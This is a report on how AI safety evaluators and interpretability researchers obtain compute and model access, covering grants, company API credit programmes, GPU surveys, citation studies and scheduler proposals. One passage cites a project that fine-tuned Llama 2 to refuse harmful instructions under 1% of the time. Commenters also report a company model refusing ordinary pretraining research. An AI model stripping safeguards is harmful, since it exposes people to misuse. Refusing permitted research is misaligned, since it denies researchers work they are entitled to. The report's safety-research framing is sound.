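An unaffiliated researcher might still have had trouble with the payment terms. AISI paid monthly in arrears and made advance payments only in exceptional cases, so grant holders had to cover their costs first. Computing credits would have helped because they require no upfront payment. The fund was for work on preventing or controlling misaligned AI, and novelty was one of its criteria, so a new interpretability method would have fitted better than a comparison of existing models.

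The fund is now closed, and AISI considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run further academic grants. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 to academic institutions and nonprofits. UK AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, with computing possible case by case. AISI can also help a group get time on a public machine, as it did for Geodesic on Isambard-AI.

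Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, local computing and workspace in San Francisco or Berlin. It gives priority to projects that use AI to do the research.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme that gives outside researchers API credits. The terms in the table come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

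| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, more in rare cases |
| Eligible applicants | People affiliated with a university or research organisation, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Review | March, June, September and December | First Monday of each month |
| Duration | 12 months | None stated |
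| Models | Publicly available models | Standard models, without fine-tuning |

Anthropic lists no affiliation requirement, so its programme is one of the few that an unaffiliated researcher can apply to alone. The odds may be poor, since Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, and it replies only to successful ones. OpenAI is especially interested in researchers with few resources, but it ties the credits to the institution named in the application, so a researcher who changes university has to apply again.

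$1,000 is enough for a short evaluation, such as the main benchmark runs in *Reasoning Shift*, but too little for long agent tests or for many repeated attempts with an expensive model. One NAIRR project asked for 16 times that amount in OpenAI tokens. OpenAI also gives academics free ChatGPT accounts, but R&D World describes that programme as support for scientific work. An evaluator who has to send thousands of questions automatically still needs an API.

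Credits do not give researchers access to a model's parameters or activations. OpenAI nevertheless lists interpretability among its areas of interest, and asks how its models work "mechanistically" and what concepts they use. A researcher with API credits can study these questions only through prompts and outputs, for example by changing the wording of a prompt and comparing the answers. The researcher could learn more from an open-weight model, but could not be sure that the closed model works the same way.

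### Depending on the company under study

The company that gives out the credits also chooses the research topics, runs the model and can close the researcher's account. Anthropic may reject an application for any reason and does not explain its decisions. If a researcher published an embarrassing result and was then refused more credits, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the result was the reason. Neither programme makes credits conditional on favourable results, but a researcher who expects to apply again has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

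The problem matters most in practice for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Participants in Anthropic's programme must follow its ordinary usage policy, and the company's enforcement team acts when an account's prompts break the rules too often. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption. Anthropic directs people who study jailbreaks, ways around a model's safeguards, to a separate bug bounty programme. The easiest way to test Anthropic's models aggressively is therefore to know someone who works there, which is a poor basis for independent scrutiny. OpenAI lets suspended researchers appeal.

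Researchers who pay for API access with another funder's money don't need the company's credits, but they still depend on the company because it controls the account. If they test an open-weight model on a shared supercomputer instead, they don't need credits, and the developer can't switch off a copy they have already downloaded.

Company money also reaches researchers through public funds. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for AISI's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the first round. OpenAI says the money did not influence selection and only let the fund support more projects that had already passed review. However, AISI's published rules for the round let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so they did not require OpenAI to stay out of the scoring, though it may well have done so.

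### Why the companies limit access

Anthropic offers a flat award and makes no individual replies or exemptions, mainly because the number of applicants would otherwise make a free programme hard to manage. It also cites the safety and integrity of its systems, and gives unreleased models only to a very small number of partners that test them before release. OpenAI checks applicants and their institutions to prevent fraud.

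Research done on the CAIS cluster partly supports this caution, at least for fine-tuning. In one project that CAIS describes, researchers with a budget of a few hundred dollars cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1%. A company that offered fine-tuning to thousands of barely vetted applicants would be taking a real risk.

These reasons are weaker for established research groups. Anthropic already has an internal process for approving exemptions and labelling the accounts that get them, so it could open that process to outside groups with a good record and secure systems, whether or not they know anyone at the company.

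### From an award to permitted use

A researcher who wins credits or a free account may still need their employer's permission to use them. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) calls the gap between receiving an award and being authorised to use it for research the "authorization gap". She considered 15 access programmes and, on 19 September 2026, coded the public terms of the ten that met her criteria. AI companies ran six of the ten, universities or a university consortium ran three, and the other was NAIRR.

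Across the ten programmes, Lavinda found three hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, though she had expected many. The terms were much vaguer about what happens after an award. Two separate AI-assisted passes coded the same documents, and the table shows how many of the ten programmes each pass counted. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between the passes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

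| Finding | First pass | Second pass | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on the type of institution | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| No stated duration | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| No measure of use or outcomes | 7 | 7 | 0.49 |
| No statement of who is liable | 5 | 7 | 0.36 |
| No clear path from award to use without the institution | 8 | 9 | 0.28 |

The first two rows are the most reliable. The last row needs the most care because it combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones. Even where the two passes agree perfectly, both can be wrong, because they covered only the documents that Lavinda had saved. For example, they coded NAIRR as having no stated duration, although its research awards last up to 12 months. The figures therefore partly reflect where a programme publishes its rules.

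Lavinda also followed one award at a US university, for a project she led. An AI company had given her research team a workspace with 25 seats. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether her team, including supervised students, could use the workspace with public or otherwise unrestricted scientific information. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later she had received no decision or request for documents, and had not been told who was responsible. The university still had not replied when she published the paper.

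This is a single case that Lavinda chose because she was involved in it, and she supplied the date from which the 18 days are counted. It shows that an award can get stuck this way, but not how often that happens. Eighteen days is also shorter than the wait for many of the allocations covered so far. It is more worrying that the policy required a review without specifying who would decide or by when.

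Of the three example applicants, the university lecturer is most exposed to this problem. The nonprofit researcher can probably get an answer from a colleague the same day, and the unaffiliated researcher has nobody to ask. Lavinda recommends that programmes report how many awards people actually use, how long they take to start, and whether the work is still active after, for example, 90 days. A funder could then tell whether its credits were reaching anyone.

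### The case for equal model access

Credits can be used only on models that a company has released, while its own staff may have better ones. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, calls this difference the model access gap and argues that safety researchers outside the companies should make closing it one of their top priorities.

The essay argues that as AI does more research, outsiders with the best models could direct a great deal of AI labour towards safety, which might help more than hiring ten times as many people. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind internal ones. If progress speeds up, the same delay will put outsiders further behind. In the forecast it uses, AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast for insiders in June 2028, and perhaps twice as fast for outsiders whose models are three months older. By February 2029, research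 is 84 times as fast for insiders and 9 times as fast for outsiders, so the insiders' advantage has grown from 1.4 times to more than nine times.

Those numbers depend on a forecast of extremely rapid progress. According to the essay, they probably overstate the gap, because many outsiders work on problems that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software. The basic point also holds if progress is slower, as long as it keeps accelerating.

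The essay ranks five causes of the gap, from most to least serious: companies not releasing a model at all, releasing it late, adding safeguards that block legitimate work, charging too much or limiting use, and withholding fine-tuning. This order suits people who want to use a model as a research assistant. A commenter on the essay points out that people who study models have different needs, including fine-tuning and access to internals. An older model with readable activations is often more useful to an interpretability researcher than the newest model without them.

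Commenters disagreed about how much safeguards interfere with research. One reported that Anthropic's Fable blocked any work involving pretraining, even on toy models. Another had used it for about 2 million tokens of interpretability work on small models without trouble. These are anecdotes from the model's first days in use, but they suggest that a researcher can't easily predict what a company's filters will block.

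Security is the hardest objection to answer. The models that companies hold back are often those that could do the most damage, and each additional user could misuse the model or lose control of an account. Fine-tuning could also leak trade secrets. One commenter replies that the added risk would be small if, for example, only a fifth as many outsiders as employees had access. Companies will also want to rely less on trusting their own staff, so they will have to build safer forms of access anyway.

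That reply is fairly convincing for a few organisations with professional security, but much weaker for unaffiliated researchers, whom a company would find much harder to vet. Good security also doesn't guarantee access. According to the essay, Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model to organisations that run critical infrastructure, not to those with the best security.

Special access can also discourage criticism. Some people in the discussion thought evaluators had good reason not to reveal such access, because other groups would then pester the company for it too. Another participant objected that safety organisations should not make the companies' arguments for them. Practice varies, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has said publicly that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release. Publishing who has access and on what terms would make it easier to judge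 how independent the resulting research is.

### The example projects with reserved compute and credits

The table shows the options open in December 2026. The credits apply only to closed models, so researchers can't use them to run the small evaluation as designed, but they can use them to ask a closed model some of the same questions for comparison.

| Applicant | Small evaluation (1,920 GPU hours) | Mid-size interpretability study (23,040) | Large evaluation campaign (99,840) |
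|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturer | CAIS, with a Schmidt Sciences safety grant; credits for a closed-model comparison | CAIS, with the same grant | CAIS, with the same grant, but probably slowly |
| Nonprofit researcher | Same as the lecturer | Same as the lecturer | Same as the lecturer |
| Unaffiliated researcher | Anthropic credits for a closed-model comparison | No open route | No open route |

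Anthropic's programme has the better timing, with its next review due on 7 December. OpenAI also reviews applications this month, but successful applicants usually wait another four to six weeks for their credits.

A company fellowship could give the unaffiliated researcher much more. Almeida (2026), in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*, reports that fellows get a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 of computing a month for four months. The total of about $60,000 would buy 24,000 GPU hours at $2.50 each, just enough for the mid-size study. Interpretability is one of the programme's subjects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes a similar paid programme, running from September 2026 to February 2027, that includes safety evaluation.

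Applications for OpenAI's current fellowship closed in May, and Anthropic's two 2026 cohorts were due to start in May and July, so the researcher would have to wait for another round. Anthropic's research team also mentors its fellows. A fellow studying an open-weight model from another developer could still claim some independence, but one studying Claude would rely on Claude's developer for income, computing and advice.

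## What studies show about limited compute and research

Many academic AI researchers have only a few GPUs and want more. It is harder to show that the shortage changes what they study or publish. The largest studies examine whether papers that used more GPUs get more citations, which is a different question. The most direct evidence comes from individual papers in which researchers explain what they could not do for lack of compute.

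### Surveys of academic GPU access

The figures usually cited on academic GPU access come from a small survey in April 2024. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers, about 60% of them PhD students, at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster 3 out of 5 or lower.

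The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people unhappy with their GPUs may have been more likely to answer. Even in a random sample of 50, the 85% figure could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

Four GPUs are more useful for evaluation than for training. Four 80 GB A100s can hold a model with 70 billion parameters, so a respondent who had them could run the small evaluation one model at a time. Four RTX 3090s, a popular desktop GPU with 24 GB of memory, would not be enough. The mid-size interpretability study would not fit on either set. More servers would not always help, because 41% of respondents had a cluster that could not run one job across several servers. One respondent said this ruled out models above 7 billion parameters.

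An earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found very unequal access to GPUs among language-processing researchers. Of the 229 people who gave a number, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had access to 85.6% of the GPUs reported. Researchers at small companies had some of the lowest GPU counts but the least trouble running their experiments. GPU counts are therefore a poor measure of shortage without information about what people want to run.

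No newer general survey seems to have replaced the one from 2024. Allen and Taufer still relied on it in November 2026. They called for new surveys and interviews, and noted that there is little systematic data on how funding trends affect smaller and regional institutions.

### GPUs and citations

For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,889 papers on large pre-trained models that eight AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract GPU details from the papers and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median paper used four GPUs. The number of GPUs correlated modestly with citations, and the GPUs' total speed correlated more strongly.

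In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest set it mentioned by their theoretical peak speed. The 2025 median equals four A100s, so the typical figure from the 2024 survey may still be about right for researchers who publish at these conferences.

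| | Hao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a usable number of GPUs | About 17% | 38.5% |
| Papers in the citation analysis | Not stated separately | 2,194, all from 2020 to 2023 |
| Measure of compute | Number of GPUs, and their total speed | Largest set of GPUs, by total speed |
| Adjustments | None reported | Topic, year, conference, team size, number of organisations |
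| Link with citations | Modest for number, stronger for speed, no coefficient given | 3.5 percentile points for ten times the compute |

The 3.5-point effect is small. For a paper ranked in the middle for its topic and year, ten times the compute would be associated with a rank of about 53.5 out of 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 5.8 points. Adding compute to the statistical model explained only another 0.42% of the variation in citation rank. With a different way of ranking citations, the effect was 1.3 points and could easily have been zero.

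In the same study, ten times the compute was associated with 61% more expected citations. This much larger number could truthfully be used to argue that compute matters, but the few papers that collect an enormous number of citations probably affect it much more than they affect ranks.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that papers with more compute tend to get more citations. Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in citations between papers compute explains. Among the papers they put in the top fifth for compute, 14.5% were also in the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Most of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from the word "ensure". More compute went with better odds of being highly cited but did not ensure it, since most high-compute papers were not highly cited.

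Hao and colleagues compared average citations across institutions with different amounts of compute. Institutions with large clusters usually also have famous researchers and plenty of money, and a simple comparison can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of the GPUs. Chen and colleagues instead compared individual papers, which removed some of these differences. When they also adjusted for the authors' earlier citations and the visibility of their institutions, the effect fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points among the papers with the necessary data. Unmeasured differences could account for the rest. Citations may also lead to more compute, since widely cited researchers find it easier to win grants for GPUs.

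Neither study measured total GPU hours. By Chen and colleagues' measure, GISTBench's half-day of scoring would be 16 times as large as the small evaluation if both used the same type of GPU, although the scoring needed fewer than half as many GPU hours. Papers also leave out failed and preliminary experiments. In 46% of the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check, the first author had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

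A worse problem for evaluation research is that Chen and colleagues' citation analysis leaves out papers by teams that test models only through an API. These teams have no GPUs to report, however much they spent.

### Projects that never became papers

Hao and colleagues added a second sample of just over 600 rejected or withdrawn submissions to one conference. These papers used less compute on average, but the two samples had very similar distributions. Both samples consist of finished work, so the comparison leaves out anyone who gave up before completing a project.

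Limited compute can greatly change what people study even when the number of GPUs a group has is only weakly linked to its citations. Suppose a group with four GPUs has ten ideas, and five of them need 64 GPUs. The group drops those five and publishes the others, which get as many citations as papers from a group with more GPUs. A citation study would find that compute made no difference, although the shortage had eliminated half of the group's ideas.

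Conferences can do little for projects that never start because researchers lack compute. COLM, a conference on language models, asks reviewers to take into account that most researchers lack large-scale compute, but this helps only submitted papers. Allocation statistics, such as Canada's small fall in applications and the concentration of US use at research universities, don't show how many projects people abandoned.

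*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that as the gap in compute between companies and universities grew, purely academic teams produced a smaller share of the research in compute-intensive areas, especially on large pre-trained models. A shortage of compute would explain this well, but the same pattern would also appear if academics moved to companies or began to write papers with them.

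### Small models in interpretability papers

Interpretability researchers often study models much weaker than the best ones they could download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a 2024 review of the field and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%. Much better open-weight models were released during that period.

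Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. Even a researcher with enough GPUs has to split a large model across them and adapt the experiment to the split. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they built NDIF to remove these obstacles.

There are also scientific reasons to choose a small model. It has fewer parts to examine, and results are easier to compare when other people have studied the same model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication study, used GPT-2 small and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters because the original study had used them, then added a Llama model with 8 billion. With more GPUs, the team might have chosen a larger third model, but it would still have used the first two.

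The methods may also limit research. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that methods for explaining how models work have lagged behind what the models can do. A researcher whose method doesn't yet give clear answers on a small model has little reason to try it on a large one.

The 60.6% figure is also too old to describe current practice. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for papers from 2025 and 2026, although one would be fairly easy to produce.

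### What it costs to test agents

Evidence on cost is better for evaluation, because several recent papers report their costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The same money would buy 16,000 GPU hours at $2.50 each. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), it paid for only one run of each combination of model and agent software. Ndzomga puts the median cost of testing one agent on most of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. With an expensive model, a single run of one benchmark could cost $2,829 before any discount for reusing stored text.

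Narrower tests are cheaper. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports that writing reports on 144 cases cost $30 with Qwen Deep Research and $307 with OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. One pass through *ResearchGym* (2026), which gives agents real AI research problems, can cost over $300 in API fees and another $360 for GPU time. The $1,000 in credits that OpenAI and Anthropic offer would cover a few such passes. But *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a team improving an agent may need dozens, because it retests the agent after every change.

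Falling prices help evaluators who study last year's AI capabilities, but those who test the newest models need more money each year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They also estimate that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. The second range is wide partly because it is based on only a handful of record-setting models on each benchmark.

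*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines how web searches can inflate agents' benchmark scores. Testing Gemini's research agent alone cost $200. Because of such costs, the team gave commercial agents only 200 questions and did its full analysis mainly on another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. The team also chose Tongyi because they could see each step of its searches.

To reduce the cost of testing agents, Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This largely preserved the ranking of agents, but predictions of their scores were less reliable. The method is fine for a leaderboard, but because it discards the hardest tasks, it is risky for a safety test of whether an agent can do something dangerous at all.

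### Tests of older and cheaper models

Many published evaluations test models that are well behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and could calculate the gap between the models tested and the best public model for 12,668. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave the date of their tests, so the larger figure may partly reflect wrong guesses about when the other tests took place.

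Medical research on large language models has a similar lag. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the newest model in a study was about 4 months old on average in early 2023 and 18 months old in mid-2026. Researchers switched to newer models, but too slowly to stop the average age from rising. If they had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

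Gringras and Salahshoor state that they do not know why researchers chose the models they did. A tight budget is one possible reason, but slow peer review or the wish to compare results with earlier papers could also explain much of the lag. The most revealing cases are papers that tested a cheap model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the stronger GPT-4o was already available, because cost might explain that choice but slow publication cannot.

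### A study that could separate cause from correlation

Interviews are the simplest way to find out why people dropped a project or chose a weaker model. Bucknall and Trager's interviews found researchers who had abandoned projects because they lacked access to the most capable models, a problem more GPUs would not have solved. In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), students describe learning AI largely as mathematics because they had no GPUs for experiments. This is direct testimony that a shortage prevents work, though it concerns AI education and research in general. No one seems to have published interviews with evaluators or interpretability researchers about which projects they gave up for lack of compute.

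Allocation lotteries could provide stronger evidence. When UKRI draws lots among Gateway applications in the same tier, chance decides who gets the GPU hours. If winners and losers later differ by more than chance would produce, the award caused the difference, not talent or reputation.

Before the draw, applicants would record which models they planned to study, how many runs they needed, and what they would do if they lost. A year later, researchers would ask all the applicants what they had done, including those who had published nothing. If most losers had carried out the same plan on other GPUs, the award made little difference. If they had switched to smaller models, cut the number of repeats or given up, the study would have measured the effect that citation studies miss.

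If 60% of winners and 40% of losers completed their original plan, the study would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One programme may not have that many evaluation and interpretability projects in its lotteries, so several might have to combine their data. Gateway losers can apply again in the next round, and some will win, so the analysis should keep everyone in the group from their first draw, even though this makes the effect look smaller.

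A lottery study would miss people who never apply, including unaffiliated researchers, who are not eligible. A survey every six months could record which projects these people had considered and dropped, and whether the main obstacle was GPUs, access to a model, engineering help or time. People may blame GPUs too readily, so the study could offer free computing time to a random half of those who named GPUs. If few of them then finished the project, something else was probably holding them back. Giving 100 people enough time for a small evaluation would cost $480,000 at $2.50 per GPU hour.

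## Proposals for allocating compute differently

The most detailed recent proposals come from a UK project on linking the country's research computers into a federation, in which separately owned machines share services such as logins and applications. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) treats the settings of a batch scheduler as policy, because they determine who gets to run a job and when. It makes eight recommendations to the network that coordinates the federation.

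The evidence comes from interviews and a survey. The interviews were with staff at seven UK organisations, including DSIT, UKRI's infrastructure programme and DiRAC, a supercomputing service for theoretical physics and astronomy. The survey drew ten responses, six from people who run or support the machines and four from funders, policy staff and institutions. The evidence therefore includes a lot about operators' problems but little about applicants, especially rejected ones.

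The team also asked for UK job logs, but no organisation could release any on workable terms in time. Their simulations use a year of logs from Anvil, a supercomputer at Purdue University in the United States.

### Occupancy and utilisation

Occupancy is the computing time a job reserves, and utilisation is the part of that time in which the processors do useful work. Suppose an interpretability researcher reserves a node of four GPUs for an eight-hour interactive session. All four GPUs compute for two of those hours and sit idle for the other six while the researcher reads results and writes the next experiment. Occupancy is 32 GPU hours and utilisation is 8, so efficiency, which is utilisation divided by occupancy, is 25%.

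Zachariadis and colleagues want every machine in the federation to report this ratio, along with at least one measure of research results. They argue that charging for occupancy rewards people who reserve too much. This is only partly convincing, since a user who pays for idle GPUs already has a reason to reserve fewer. Their more convincing argument is that a funder can't tell from occupancy-based accounts how much of the time the GPUs were doing any work.

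Evaluation would score higher on this ratio than interpretability. A batch of 100,000 questions can keep its GPUs busy almost the whole time, while the session above may have been very productive with a ratio of 25%. The operators interviewed recognised this problem, because interactive sessions have to stay on to preserve their state. If a programme used the ratio to decide future awards, it would need a separate standard for interactive work, or a hosted model that several teams could share.

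### Why researchers ask for more time than they need

Researchers set a time limit for every job, and many schedulers stop a job that reaches its limit. Researchers seldom know exactly how long a job will take. A longer limit makes the scheduler less likely to stop the job before it finishes, but the job usually waits longer in the queue because the scheduler needs a larger gap to fit it in.

Zachariadis and colleagues describe the choice with a formula for the expected benefit of a request:

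E[U] = E[V − κW − h]

V is the value of the finished job, W is the waiting time, κ is the value lost per hour of waiting, and h is any penalty for a bad estimate. In the simplest version, a job that the scheduler stops early is worth nothing.

In this example, a job has a 50% chance of needing 8 hours, a 40% chance of needing 10 and a 10% chance of needing 14. The finished job is worth 100 points, minus 1 point for each hour of waiting. The waiting times in the table are invented.

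| | Request 10 hours | Request 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the scheduler stops the job early | 10% | 0% |
| Wait in the queue | 5 hours | 12 hours |
| Expected benefit without a penalty | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| Expected benefit with a charge of 1 point per unused hour | 84.5 | 83.4 |

Without a penalty for unused hours, a researcher whose job will probably finish within 10 hours does better by requesting 14. A small charge for unused hours makes 10 the better request. The queue then moves faster, but one job in ten reaches its time limit before it finishes.

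Evaluators can tolerate such a charge better than most users, because they can save each answer as it arrives and restart from the last one. A newcomer who can't yet estimate running times would lose more. The model also covers a gentler rule that returns overrunning jobs to the queue. The model explains the behaviour, but none of the simulations tests these penalties, so they don't show which remedy works.

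### Four experiments on mostly synthetic data

The real jobs in Anvil's logs used only about a quarter of the simulated machine, too little to test a scheduler. The team therefore grouped these jobs by features such as size and running time, generated artificial jobs with the same structure, and raised the demand. Every result in the table comes from this synthetic data, except for the comparison with the real logs in the second row.

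| Experiment | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Priority settings | Search for the best weights on waiting time, recent use, job size and service tier | Four representative settings gave average waits of 342 to 380 minutes, and none was best on every measure |
| 2. Simple rules against a near-optimal schedule | Compare ordinary rules with a schedule that knows every job in advance | Average wait of 113 minutes for first come, first served, 81 for priority by size, and 84 for the near-optimal schedule. On the real logs, every rule gave 2 to 5 minutes |
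| 3a. Running times | Shorten 20% of the jobs | Average wait fell from 222 to 195 minutes, and the waits of many unchanged jobs shifted too |
| 3b. Deadlines | Give each of 500 jobs a deadline and a scientific value | Ordinary rules finished about 340 on time and kept 65% to 68% of the value. The schedule with full information finished all 500 |
| 4. Two linked machines | Let jobs move from a busy machine to a quiet one | Average wait fell from 128 minutes to 4 when each job went wherever it looked fastest, and to 9 with a rule protecting the receiving machine |

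The second experiment is the most reassuring for operators, because a simple rule came close to a schedule made with perfect information. The simple rule's average wait was slightly shorter, which is possible because the near-optimal schedule minimised a weighted measure of delay rather than the average wait. Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that centres should tune their schedulers rather than replace them. If they are right, small applicants would gain more from changes to the rules for getting an allocation than from better scheduling software.

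In the first experiment, a separate search that aimed only at short waits found a setting with an average wait of 966 minutes, almost three times the 342 minutes from the broader search. The team labels both workloads as the same synthetic one. A search with a single aim should do at least as well on that aim as a search with several, so the runs either differed in some unstated way or stopped too early. This weakens the team's claim that pursuing one goal damages the others.

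The deadline experiment matters most for evaluators, who may need results before a new model replaces the one they are testing. Ordinary rules had a shorter average wait than the full-information schedule (about 560 minutes, compared with 1,055) but missed almost a third of the deadlines. A programme that reports only average waits could look efficient even if many results arrive too late to be useful.

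The fourth experiment did not measure how much the arriving jobs delayed the receiving machine's own users, so the argument for the protective rule relies largely on an analogy with road traffic. It also modeled moving a job as a simple time penalty and left out data transfer, which is a serious omission for an interpretability team with an 800 GB model.

Each figure comes from a single simulation run. The simulated machines had only CPUs, except for one with GPUs in part of the fourth experiment, so the figures are a poor guide to waiting times on an AI supercomputer.

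### What each design would change

Size, affiliation, subject and limits on inference each keep researchers off shared machines, and a proposal that removes one barrier may leave the others in place. The table shows whether each proposal would lower each barrier if a programme changed nothing else.

| Design | Size | Affiliation | Subject | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick route with a reserved share | Yes, for small projects | No | Partly | No |
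| Partial randomisation | No | No | Partly | No |
| Distributed peer review | Partly | No | No | No |
| Portable credits | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Artificial currency | Yes, within a budget | No | Yes, for budget holders | Partly |

### A quick route and a reserved share for small requests

Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a light, rapid route for small, exploratory and early-career projects, alongside ordinary peer review. They estimate it would take about six months to set up and cost £30,000 a year, or about a third of one person's time. AIRR's Gateway route already works much like this. The recommendation would extend the idea to other UK machines, but it doesn't specify a maximum project size. The mid-size interpretability study would fit within a limit of 25,000 GPU hours but not one of 15,000.

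The proposal's main argument for skipping review is that reviewing takes too much work. Operators reported that allocation reviews take 60 to 100 person-hours, but it isn't clear whether that covers one application or a whole round. DiRAC assesses about 67 applications a round, judging the science and the computing plan separately. The project's own budgets imply staff costs of about £53 an hour, assuming a 1,700-hour working year. If the hours are for one application, each review costs £3,000 to £5,000, which is about what the small evaluation's computing time is worth. If they cover a round of 67, the cost is £50 to £80 per application, and the argument for skipping review is much weaker.

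They also say that manual review, rather than hardware, prevents programmes from growing. This is hard to accept for GPUs, because Isambard-AI is always full and Canada could award only 31% of the GPU time that researchers requested. Faster review would give researchers earlier decisions without adding GPU hours.

Reserving 5% of Isambard-AI's capacity for small projects would give them about 2.4 million GPU hours a year, enough for more than 1,200 small evaluations or 100 mid-size studies. Bristol's staff already have a share of that size. Reserved GPUs could stand idle when few people apply, but the scheduler can assign them to ordinary jobs until a small project needs them. A large team might also split its work into many small requests. Limiting each group to one active project would prevent most of this, although a laboratory could still apply under several names.

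Quick decisions also mean that some computing time will go to untested projects that fail. The loss from one failed small evaluation is at most $4,800 of computing, and a programme can reduce it by releasing the time in stages. Zachariadis and colleagues also propose comparing what each project requested with what it used, and adjusting its future priority accordingly. They want the penalties to be mild and open to appeal, with a grace period for newcomers. DiRAC already follows up when a small project uses less than 50% of its time or a large one less than 80%.

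This arrangement would suit evaluators who have always worked through APIs, because they would no longer need a record of GPU use to get started. But the check has to allow for good reasons to leave hours unused. A team may use only half its hours because a small pilot answered the question, and a penalty would encourage it to use the rest on pointless runs.

A quick access route can also make a project's subject less of a barrier if staff check only whether the work is feasible and suits the machine. It does not change job time limits or other limits on inference.

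Programmes could find out how often these barriers matter by adopting a common standard for data on computing jobs, which the project also recommends. The standard includes anonymised reasons for refusing requests, so a funder could see how many projects were refused because of their size or subject, which current statistics don't show.

### Lotteries after review and before it

UKRI uses partial randomisation when good applications for AIRR exceed the available computing time. The method has a longer record in research grants. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, introduced it for small grants in 2022. Its Fellows judge about 60% of applications good enough to fund, and the Academy chooses among those at random.

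Applications to the British Academy rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 after it introduced partial randomisation, according to *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The share of awards held by researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, close to their share of applications. The share going to independent researchers and to institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London hardly changed, from 85% to 87%. These figures compare years before and after the change, so other factors could explain part of the difference. More applications also reduce each applicant's chance of an award unless the budget grows.

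In its 2024 funding round, a German foundation for innovation in higher education used a lottery to decide who could submit a full proposal (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*). More than 6,000 people submitted a short expression of interest, and the foundation drew 500 of them at random. It received 461 full proposals and funded 152 after peer review. Women received 47% of the awards, up from 38% in 2022, when the foundation accepted applications in order of arrival.

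Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone had applied in the usual way. The second figure relies on applicants' own estimates of their hours and of how likely they would have been to write a full proposal. Most of the saving comes from having fewer full proposals to write, since each one took applicants and their collaborators about 72 hours. A compute programme with a one-page form would save much less. Drawing lots first makes more sense for awards that require long proposals, such as the largest Swiss grants.

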